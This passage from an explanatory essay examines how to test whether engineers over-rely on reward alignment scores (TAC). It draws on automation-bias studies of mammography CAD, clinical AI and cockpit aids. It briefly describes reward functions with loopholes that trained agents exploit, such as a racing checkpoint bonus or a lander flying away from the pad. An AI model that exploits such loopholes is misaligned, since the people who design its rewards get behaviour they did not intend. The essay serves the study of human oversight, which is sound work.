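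Language models can write more candidate reward functions. The eight that a model wrote for the button-pressing robot, with success rates from 0% to 89%, would be a useful start.

The second step is to score every candidate on the trajectories that reviewers will see. Scoring them again on a much larger sample with more varied behaviour helps, because a big difference between the two scores shows that the small sample made the first score misleading.

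Third, the researcher trains agents on each candidate, using several algorithms and random seeds. Several algorithms are needed because how well a reward function works can depend on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 107 reward functions separately for each of four algorithms, by how well the trained agents performed. The rankings for any two algorithms correlated only weakly, at −0.08 to 0.25. One function averaged about 46 fed steps per episode with one algorithm and almost none with another. A function that fails with only one algorithm is a poor test item, because a reviewer who approved it could reasonably blame the algorithm.

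An average can hide large differences between agents trained on the same reward function. In the grid-world study, the function with an average of 39 fed steps had a standard deviation of 39, so some agents did well on it and others learned almost nothing. Two of the bad functions averaged just over one fed step, with standard deviations below 1, so they are much safer to label as bad.

For a small world like Hungry-Thirsty, a computer can also calculate a near-optimal policy without learning, and Booth and colleagues did this for all 12 layouts. The calculation separates two kinds of failure that look alike after training. If the calculated policy is bad, the reward function rewards the wrong behavior. If that policy is good but trained agents do badly, the function is only hard to learn from.

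Training enough agents is feasible for simple tasks. Booth and colleagues needed between 3 and 11 minutes to train each agent with the more complex algorithms. At that rate, training on 107 functions with three algorithms and ten seeds would take about 160 to 590 hours on one machine, and much less time on several. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, which also proposes the TAC, similarly compared the scores of human-designed functions with their training performance.

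The fourth step is to sort the candidates by score and true performance.

| | Good true performance | Bad true performance |
|---|---|---|
| High score | The score is right to pass it | **Misleading item** |
| Low score | False alarm | The score is right to warn |

The researcher should set the cut-offs for good and bad functions before looking at the results, and leave a gap between them. In Hungry-Thirsty, for example, "good" could mean at least 30 fed steps and "bad" fewer than five. If reviewers will choose between two functions, the researcher should look for misleading pairs, in which the clearly worse function has the higher score. False alarms, which are good functions with low scores, are also worth keeping because they can show whether low scores lead reviewers to reject good functions.

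Last, the researcher keeps only the misleading items whose defect an unaided reviewer can find from the material on the screen. The screen must show different material depending on why the score is wrong.

| Why the score is wrong | What a reviewer needs in order to notice |
|---|---|
| The sample omits a loophole | Readable code and the rules of the task |
| The expert made a mistake | A written goal, and data that contradict the ranking |
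| A grave disagreement counts as one pair | The returns, or a plot of both rankings, with the clips |
| The small sample is unrepresentative | A flaw visible in the code, since the sample gives no clue |
| The reward is too sparse | The code, the training budget, and how often an untrained agent succeeds |

For each item, the researcher can write one sentence stating the defect and where a reviewer could see it. If that sentence needs information that isn't on the screen, the researcher has to drop the item. The author of an item is a bad judge of its difficulty, so a few engineers who will not take part in the main study should then try it without the score. But if ten people guess at random between two functions, at least seven will pick the right one about 17% of the time, so some items that pass a small pilot will still be too hard.

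## What studies of computer-aided mammography found

Radiology researchers have already collected cases where a computer aid is wrong and tested professionals on them. Most of this work concerns breast cancer screening, in which a trained reader, usually a radiologist, looks at a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall her for further tests.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses the same images and marks areas that might contain a cancer. The reader is supposed to examine both the marked areas and the rest of the image before deciding. An alignment score puts a reviewer in much the same position, because it also comes from an automatic check that takes few resources to run, is usually right and leaves the decision to a person.

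CAD marks differ from reward alignment scores in that they show where to look, while a score sums up a whole reward function. Older CAD software also raised many false alarms. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a leading product that marked about 90% of cancers but averaged two marks per case. Readers had to dismiss most of the marks, so a case with none probably looked safe.

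### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In an earlier British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without CAD. CAD made no significant difference to their sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled) or their specificity (the share of healthy women they did not recall). But the software had failed on only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, and Alberdi and colleagues needed more failures to study how readers respond to them, so they put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. CAD had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, marking only the wrong places in 11 and nothing in nine.

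Twenty readers from the original trial judged the new set with CAD. They recalled 52% of the cancers, whereas the figure with CAD in the trial was 76%. Alberdi and colleagues recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD, to find out whether CAD had misled the first group or the cancers were hard to see.

| Cancers, by what CAD did | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
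| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Left unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

Both explanations were partly right. The readers without CAD also did worse than usual, and six experienced readers who re-examined the cancers considered several of them invisible. After Alberdi and colleagues removed six cancers for this reason, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%.

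The main weakness is that Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The top row of the table suggests that the groups did differ. Correct marks should not make a cancer harder to find, yet the group with CAD recalled 9 points fewer of the correctly marked cancers. This gap was not statistically significant, but subtracting it from the other rows would reduce the effect of misplaced marks from 13 points to 4, and the effect of missing marks from 25 points to 16. These adjusted figures are rough, because the difference between the groups may not be the same on easy and hard cancers. Still, the missing marks probably did harm, while the evidence on misplaced marks is weaker.

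Readers with CAD also did slightly better on the unmarked healthy cases, clearing 94% of them, compared with 88% without CAD. They seem to have treated the absence of marks as a sign of health. Readers could reasonably have learned this habit in the original trial, where each set of 60 cases contained one or two unmarked cancers and between 6 and 11 unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, so the same habit led readers to miss cancers.

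Some readers may have ended their search early. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that others may have noticed something odd and then dismissed it because CAD had not marked it. A reviewer could likewise dismiss a suspicious line in a reward function because the function had a high score.

### Gains and losses that cancelled out

If missing marks do this much harm, the original trial should show some sign of it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the paper forms on which the trial's readers had marked suspicious areas. They left out the most obvious cancers, which every reader had recalled both with and without CAD, and examined 82 areas of cancer in the rest. CAD had correctly marked 48 of these areas, and readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to call them suspicious with CAD than without it. For the other 34 areas, readers were 3.7 points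 less likely to do so with CAD. Across all 82 areas, the average change was a drop of 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

These effects are much smaller than in the 2004 study, but they are easier to trust because the same people read the same images with and without CAD, in random order. They also rule out the simplest explanation of the trial's result, that readers ignored CAD.

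The forms also showed that in 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer, the reader had marked a harmless area and missed the cancer. The trial had counted these recalls as correct decisions.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, examined whether CAD affected weak and strong readers differently. They measured each reader's skill without CAD as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so random guessing would score 0 and perfect reading 1. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They then used these two numbers to estimate the probability that a given reader would recall a given cancer with and without CAD, and took the difference as the effect of CAD.

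They then used the estimates to divide the readers and cancers into groups and checked the raw results. With CAD, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, or about 32 more recalls in nearly 2,000 readings. The six strongest readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 hardest cancers when using CAD, or about 13 fewer recalls in 89 readings. CAD had missed most of those 15 cancers.

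The loss among the strongest readers is based on very few decisions, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were. Luck may also explain part of the loss, because readers picked for doing well on one test tend to do worse on the next, with or without an aid. Without CAD, the six strongest readers recalled 40% of the hardest cancers and the other readers 29%. If that whole gap were luck, about 11 points of the 14.5-point loss would have happened even without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that luck had little influence, because skill and sensitivity were only weakly related across all readers, but that does not settle how much it affected these six.

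The 2008 analysis largely avoids the problem, because it measured skill and difficulty over both readings. It also found a loss among the most skilled 10% to 20% of readers, on areas of medium difficulty. But CAD had marked those areas correctly, so the loss can't have come from readers relying on the absence of a mark. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks distracted strong readers, or that these readers had learned from so many false marks to doubt a marked area. CAD probably did hinder some strong readers, but overreliance may not be the only reason.

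### A message in place of marks

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the marks with a short message beside the mammogram. This is closer to an alignment score, because the message gives an overall verdict without showing where the problem is. The participants were 152 volunteers from a university research panel, not radiologists, and they first practised until they could recognise a cancer. Each then judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The message flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

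The four experiments differed in the wording of the message and in how often it appeared.

| Experiment | Message on flagged images | Message on other images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer Present | None |
| 2 | Cancer Likely | None |
| 3 | Cancer Present | Cancer Absent |
| 4 | Cancer Likely | Cancer Not Likely |

Overall, participants missed more of the unflagged cancers than of the flagged ones, and they raised more false alarms on flagged healthy images. The difference in missed cancers was larger in the two experiments where every image had a message, and participants in those experiments also missed more cancers in total. Participants missed the fewest cancers in the first experiment. In the second, they unexpectedly missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar have no good explanation for this. An alignment score appears for every reward function,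 so it is most like the experiments with a message on every image.

Nobody judged the images without messages, so the results are limited as evidence of over-reliance. Suppose people miss 40% of cancers unaided, 25% when a message correctly flags them, and 40% when it doesn't. The aid would only have helped, but Patterson and Kunar would count the 15-point difference as over-reliance. Their results show that a message beside the image influences people's decisions, but not that people would have found the unflagged cancers without it.

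A simulation with radiology trainees used an even closer equivalent of an alignment score, a single estimate of cancer risk generated by a language model. The trainees placed each case in a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and separately chose what to do about the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that when the estimate was wrong, trainees chose care to fit it in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. They chose the right care after a wrong category in only 4.3% of evaluations. People can evidently judge a case correctly and still act on a wrong number, so a study that only asks whether they noticed the problem would miss some of the harm.

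### Wrong advice from newer AI

Modern AI systems detect cancers better than early CAD did, but readers still follow their mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

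| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but they combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of incorrect ones. As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone.

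*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included that comparison. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The AI had missed 14 of the cancers. The readers' median sensitivity on those 14 fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, which means they detected about ten of the cancers alone and between five and six with the AI.

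Everyone read the cases without the AI first, so some of the drop could come from a change in the readers over time. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked. If readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and also cleared more healthy women.

Eye-tracking evidence counts somewhat against this. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers' gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, and that change was tiny. On cancers the AI had missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. A change in gaze isn't necessarily harmful either. In a 2025 study described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI spent less time looking at the unmarked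 parts of the breast and were more accurate overall.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers secretly made 30% of the AI's recommendations wrong by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36% of cases when they saw it first, and changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 34% when they saw it after making their own judgement. Radiologists may ordinarily disagree by one category, so some of these changes could reflect reasonable deference to a second opinion.

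Pathologists make similar errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI model. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. The experts' estimates improved on average with the AI, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI and got the answer wrong. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it did make them larger.

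The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher. But some of these experts would have changed their minds anyway. In the British mammography trial, readers' two decisions on the same case differed about 28% of the time. A researcher who counts only changes from right to wrong will attribute some of this ordinary inconsistency to the aid.

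More experienced people generally followed wrong advice less often. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced people relied less on the AI, and in Pesapane's study the most experienced radiologists followed wrong advice that came first in 30% of cases, against 42% for the least experienced. This is compatible with the finding that CAD hindered the strongest readers, because strong readers have more correct answers to lose. Suppose a strong reader working alone would find 80% of the cancers that an aid misses, but misses a quarter of those when using the aid. That reader's detection rate for these cancers falls by 20 percentage points. A weak reader who would find 30% alone, and misses half of those when using the aid, falls by 15 points.

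### Why screening with AI can still find more cancers

The largest trial of AI in screening randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to mammography screening with or without AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Epocrates, a medical reference service, adds that specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. Earlier interim results showed that AI reduced the reading workload by 44%.

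This does not contradict the reader studies, which deliberately include many of the AI's failures. As in the earlier example of 100 reward decisions, an aid can improve results overall while making people worse on its rare failures. Suppose the AI misses 10% of cancers and readers do as badly on those as readers did in the study by Taib and colleagues. The first row of this table gives the detection rates on the other 90% needed to produce the Swedish totals.

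| | Share of cancers | Detected without AI | Detected with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the cancer | 90% | 74% | 85% |
| AI misses the cancer | 10% | 71% | 39% |
| All cancers | 100% | 73.8% | 80.5% |

An 11-point gain on the cancers that the AI marks would be enough to hide a 32-point loss on the rest. Nobody knows whether this happened in Sweden, because the published totals do not separate marked cancers from unmarked ones.

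The trial also compared two ways of organising screening, rather than the same reader with and without an aid. Conti, Capetti and colleagues explain in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that two radiologists read every examination in the control group. In the other group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists in this group viewed each examination first without the AI's marks and then with them. So the benefit may come partly from sending the riskiest examinations to a second reader, and the first look without marks may have limited overreliance on the AI.

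The trial's results limit how much harm the AI could have done overall. Cancers that screening misses often appear before the next appointment, and HealthDay (2026) gives the rate of such cancers as 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without. If the AI led radiologists to miss some cancers, the programme as a whole made up for those misses.

Checking less can be the right response to a good aid. In a large German screening study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that an AI had labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, the detection rate would still have been about 17% higher than with ordinary screening.

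### What these designs teach

A study of overreliance needs far more of the aid's failures than ordinary use would provide, but participants may notice this and become unusually suspicious. Alberdi and colleagues guarded against this by including ten cancers that the software marked correctly, almost as many as the 11 to 13 in each set of the original trial, so readers saw it succeed about as often as before. This seems to have worked on at least some readers. Only ten of the 20 returned the final questionnaire, but five of those ten thought the marks were more useful than in the trial.

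Because of oversampling, the overall error rate also does not measure the error rate in normal use. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* therefore treats its findings as differences between ways of working, and reweights its accuracy figures to match the share of cancers in real screening. A study that oversamples an aid's failures can reweight its results in the same way if someone has measured how often those failures occur in normal use.

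The British trial collected unaided judgements of the same cases in a better way than the 2004 study, because every reader judged every case both with and without the aid, in random order and at least a week apart. If some participants also judged the cases twice without the aid, researchers could measure how often people change their minds for no particular reason.

Finally, researchers should report results by skill as well as on average, and measure skill on cases that aren't used to test the aid. Otherwise, participants who were merely lucky without the aid will look as if it had made them worse. Years of experience are easier to record but are only a proxy for skill, and a study with six or ten readers is too small to divide into groups by either measure.

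## What studies of cockpit automation found

Unlike radiologists, who can give a mammogram their full attention, pilots have to watch their instruments while flying. Psychologists have tested what happens when a computer also monitors the instruments. Several of their experiments measured workload too, so they are relevant to whether a drop in workload, like the one engineers reported with the TAC, is a sign that people have stopped checking.

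### An aid that failed on 12 events in 100

Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft while doing several tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, which took constant attention. They also pressed one button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and another whenever a gauge moved into its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't react. Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. The eight flights contained 100 map and gauge events, about one every 40 seconds.

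Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. It was right about 88 of the 100 events. It missed six, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, for example when it reported that a normal gauge was in the red zone. The experimenter told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Afterwards, all of them remembered that the gauges and map were accurate, so a misunderstanding doesn't explain what they did.

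Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. This table combines these figures with the totals in Skitka's report.

| Events, by what the aid did | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct announcement (88) | 71.9 | 83.0 | +11.2 |
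| No announcement (6) | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| Wrong directive (6) | 6.0 | 2.1 | −3.9 |
| All events (100) | 83.7 | 88.7 | +5.0 |

Skitka does not report the perfect 6.0 for students without the aid, but it can be calculated by subtracting their other results from their total. A perfect result makes sense because these students had no wrong directive to follow.

The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it failed, so one failure cancelled the benefit of about four correct announcements. If the students' behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped improving their overall accuracy once it failed on about 20% of events, but people would probably have noticed so many failures and started to check more.

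The errors were widespread among the students with the aid. About three-quarters of them followed at least three of the six wrong directives, and 23% followed all six. Only one person followed none.

Published summaries of this experiment differ. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick state in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) that the students without the aid did better on a monitoring task. That is true of the unannounced events, but the students with the aid did better in total. Skitka's NASA report gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, although 2.44 misses out of six means 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives error rates of 41% with the aid and 3% without it, which match the averages. It gives 65% as the share of wrong directives that students followed.

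### Errors without high trust or lower workload

The students underestimated both the share of events the aid caught and the accuracy of its directives, guessing that 82% of the directives were right when the true figure was 94%. This counts against the obvious explanation that they trusted the aid too much.

Trust still mattered somewhat, as students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.44. Skitka's text states the reverse, that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. But the students rated how often the aid failed, so a negative correlation means that the sceptical students did better.

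Two other beliefs were more closely related to the errors. Students who said that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for events tended to follow more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66), as did those who said that it made their responses more accurate (0.59). The students answered after the flights, so they may only have been describing what they had done. But a person can believe that an aid is wrong one time in five and still rely on it.

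The students may have failed to look at the gauges, or they may have looked and believed the aid instead. Skitka tested this with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, as the stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied. They mostly followed the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to 1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. The averages were also close to zero in scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant.

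Skitka concludes that the errors in the simulator came mainly from not checking, because people weighed the evidence sensibly once they had it. But these students had nothing to steer and no time pressure. They also preferred action in the car and nuclear scenarios. In the nuclear scenario, they tended to follow whichever source called for a shutdown. People in the simulator may therefore have followed some of the wrong directives because those directives called for action, whereas the gauges indicated that none was needed.

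Some radiology trainees categorised an image correctly and then chose care to fit a wrong risk estimate. They had already judged the evidence for themselves, so failing to look at it can't be the whole explanation outside the cockpit either.

Skitka asked the students about difficulty, nervousness, concentration and effort, using her own questions rather than the NASA-TLX. She found no significant difference in reported difficulty or effort between students with and without the aid. Students with the aid also did not steer significantly better, even though those without it had to watch the gauges and map constantly. So there is no sign that students with the aid missed events because they were paying more attention to steering.

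Overreliance can therefore occur without any drop in workload. Even if engineers in a future study reported the same workload with and without a score, they might have stopped checking.

### Pilots who remembered signs that were not there

Students have little at stake in a simulated flight, and they haven't trained for years not to rely on a single instrument. Kathleen Mosier, Skitka's collaborator, therefore tested professional pilots with experience of highly automated cockpits. She and her colleagues published these experiments in 1998 and 2001, and she looks back on them in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009).

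In one scenario, the aircraft's warning system falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, the researchers had reminded the pilots that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

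Pilots also justified the shutdown by recalling several other indicators of a fire, none of which had been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory. She thinks experience can contribute to it, because experienced pilots know what usually accompanies a fire and may see what they expect to see. She gives no comparison with beginners, so this is a plausible explanation rather than a finding.

Phantom memory is a serious problem for studies that ask reviewers how they reached a decision. An engineer who approved the racing reward function with the checkpoint loophole might sincerely but wrongly remember checking how often the car could collect the bonus. The pilots' questionnaire answers had a similar weakness, because the pilots could state the right rule but had not followed it in the simulator.

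Pilots would have had no reason to shut down a healthy engine without a false message, so the aid's part in this error is fairly clear. An experiment by other researchers compared two kinds of checklist. Aviation Today reports that 25% of the pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. The article doesn't give the number of crews, so readers can't judge how precise these percentages are.

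In the 1998 experiment, pilots who reported feeling strongly accountable for how they worked with the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier and her colleagues had also varied the accountability demands on the pilots, but this made no significant difference, and they found the link with felt accountability only in a later analysis. The link therefore doesn't show that making people accountable prevents overreliance. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, or pilots who had just checked everything may have described themselves as accountable.

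Later work by Mosier's group suggests that pilots respond to conflicting evidence when they find it. When they did, they took longer to diagnose the problem, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. But under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly and diagnosed the problem less accurately. This agrees with Skitka's view that many errors begin when people miss evidence, but it also means the evidence has to be quick to reach. A reviewer with one minute per reward function may not open the plot that would expose the mistake.

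### Competition for attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed such experiments and explained the errors in terms of attention. Researchers still dispute the exact definition of complacency, but it roughly means monitoring an aid less than one should. Parasuraman and Manzey found that this happens when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

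In Skitka's simulation, a student who stopped steering would immediately see the circle drift away, but one who stopped watching the gauges would usually notice no consequence, because the aid announced nearly every event. The longer the aid worked, the less reason there seemed to be to look. When it missed an event, the student had ten seconds to notice before the gauge returned to normal. Students can also follow a wrong directive because they didn't check the gauges.

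This can happen even without high trust. A student who expects the aid to be wrong fairly often still has to take attention from something else to check it. This could explain why the students in Skitka's experiment relied so heavily on an aid they underrated. It fits less well with the result that students without the aid watched everything and steered about as well, which suggests they had enough attention for both jobs. Perhaps the students with the aid could have checked it easily but had no habit of doing so.

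Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and report that simple practice does not remove it. People who practice with an aid that is nearly always right mostly learn that checking is unnecessary. In another of Skitka's experiments, which varied training and crew size, participants still followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong directives.

If the attention account is right, a study in which engineers judge one reward function at a time in a quiet room could underestimate the problem, because at work the same engineer may have forty candidate functions to review, a training run to watch and a colleague waiting for an answer. But some errors of this kind happen without competing tasks. The mammography readers had only the images to judge, and they still missed more cancers when the software left them unmarked.

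### Workload and failures across 18 experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published the meta-analysis that comes closest to testing whether lower workload and poorer handling of failures go together. They combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They divide what automation can do into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. By their definition, a system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over later steps or does more of the work within a step.

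For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by each outcome, treating two systems as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings, the same kind of statistic as the TAC. A tau of 1 for workload means that every increase in automation raised workload, and −1 means that every increase lowered it. The table shows the averages.

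| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Felt workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system and its surroundings are doing. Onnasch and her colleagues treated omission and commission errors as signs of lost situation awareness, and combined these with direct questions about what people knew.

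The results are reasonably clear for performance but much weaker for workload. More automation improved performance while the automation worked and worsened it when the automation failed, and both average effects differ significantly from zero in one-sided tests. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, stayed the same in four, and rose in two. The meta-analysis reports a p-value of 0.056 for the average effect on workload, but this appears to be a mistake, because the published t-statistic of −1.28 from 12 experiments gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.11. Automation often reduces workload, but these experiments do not establish that it does so in general.

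Onnasch and her colleagues conclude that better routine performance and lower workload trade off directly against situation awareness. But they correlated each outcome with the degree of automation, not with the other outcomes. Eight of the experiments measured both felt workload and performance after the automation broke down, so their individual results allow a rough comparison of those two outcomes.

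| Felt workload with more automation | Worse after a breakdown | No worse after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2 experiments | 1 experiment |
| The same | 3 experiments | 1 experiment |
| Higher | None | 1 experiment |

People did worse after a breakdown in five of the eight experiments, but workload had fallen in only two of those five, so anyone using a drop in workload as a warning sign would have missed the other three. Lower workload and lower situation awareness went together somewhat more often. Eight experiments measured both. Awareness got worse in three of the four where workload fell, and improved in the other. It also got worse in one of the four where workload did not fall.

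Eight experiments are too few to settle whether lower workload and worse performance after a breakdown are related, but they do show that either can occur without the other. The lower workload in the TAC studies is therefore not evidence for or against overreliance.

The failures in these experiments also differ from a misleading score, because the automation stopped and people had to do the whole task by hand. A wrong reward alignment score stays on the screen and looks just like a correct one. Reviewers might cope better with a missing score, which would at least prompt them to read the code.

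The meta-analysis found no sign that the number of competing tasks changed the pattern, which counts slightly against the attention account. It also found no difference between novices and experts, but only three of the 18 experiments tested experts, so it could easily have missed a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the criteria for choosing the 18 experiments reasonable, but doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform with a complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Reviewing a short reward function may resemble the simple tasks in these experiments more than running a power plant does, but that is a judgement the meta-analysis did not test.

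The trade-off looked much stronger in six of the experiments, where the lower degree of automation only gathered or analysed information and the higher one also helped to choose or carry out an action. The average correlations were 0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This result could matter for how engineers use alignment scores. But only two of the six experiments, both from Manzey's group in Berlin, measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure needs confirmation.

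An alignment score sits close to this boundary. Shown next to a single reward function, it analyses information and leaves the decision open. Showing two candidates side by side with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 comes close to recommending the first. A design tool that sorted the candidates by score and preselected the top one would go further, even though it calculated the same scores.

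## Whether engineers would make the same errors

Neither user study of the TAC was designed to show engineers misleading scores. For now, any prediction about what engineers would do depends on how closely their work resembles that of radiologists and pilots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so differences in any of these could weaken the comparison.

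### What reward reviewers can do that radiologists and pilots cannot

Reward reviewers are rarely in a hurry, unlike Skitka's students, who had ten seconds to catch a missed event while steering. Without the score, the engineers in the grid-world study took nearly three minutes over each choice. But the mammography readers also had no second task and still made errors, so working without one is not enough to prevent them.

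A reviewer can also see exactly how a TAC is calculated and inspect each pair on which the expert and the reward function disagree. With 12 trajectories and no ties, a score of 0.85 means they disagree on only five pairs, which a reviewer can check in a few minutes. But inspecting disagreements is least useful when the score is highest, because a score of 1 leaves no pairs to inspect, even if the reward function has a loophole that none of the trajectories show or a mistake that the expert shares.

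Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, summarise earlier experiments in which explaining an AI's advice reduced overreliance when checking the advice was easy compared with doing the task alone. In other experiments, explanations increased overreliance. An engineer can easily check whether a reward function ranks 12 trajectories as the expert did, but checking whether it will produce a good agent is about as hard as judging it without the score.

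Engineers' biggest advantage over radiologists is that they can train an agent on the reward function and watch what it does. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer may not find out until the patient's next appointment. Engineers usually write reward functions to train agents on them, so they would discover many of their errors anyway. If an engineer approves a function that teaches a lander to fly away from the pad, the usual result is a wasted training run.

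Rare failures are harder to catch in test drives. An agent that crashes once in 1,000 drives has about a 90% chance of completing 100 test drives without a crash. An engineer who has seen a high score might also blame the learning algorithm when the agent does badly, and spend a week adjusting it instead of the reward function.

### Why they might not check

Muslimani and colleagues left agent training out of the Lunar Lander study because it would have taken too long for people to use interactively. Participants with the alignment score went through 44 rounds of tuning on average, so training five agents after every round would have meant training 220 agents. At the 3 to 11 minutes per agent that Booth and colleagues needed for the simpler Hungry-Thirsty task, that would take 11 to 40 hours on one machine. Training five agents on the final function alone would take less than an hour. So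 on small tasks, the time required justifies skipping training during tuning, but not approving a function untested. On harder tasks, even the final check takes a long time.

Repeated training can also lead to what Muslimani and colleagues call reward overfitting. An engineer who keeps revising a reward function until one algorithm does well on it may end up with a function that works only for that algorithm or that version of the environment.

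Bad reward functions are common, but bad ones with high scores are less common. The score was higher for the worse of two Lunar Lander functions in about 15% of the clear comparisons. Skitka's aid failed about as rarely, which was rare enough for students to stop checking. Reviewers might not learn from the failures, because if a team trains only the function it chose, nobody finds out that the rejected one would have done better.

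### Tuning until the number rises

An engineer can adjust a reward function until its alignment score rises, whereas a radiologist can't edit a mammogram to stop the software from marking it, and a pilot can't alter an engine fire to make the warning go away. In the Lunar Lander study, the score updated after every change to the weights, so participants could see at once which changes raised it.

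In the racing example, adding the checkpoint bonus to the function that rewards only a finished lap raises its alignment score on the four sampled trajectories from 0.71 to 1. An engineer who follows the score will therefore add the bonus and create the loophole.

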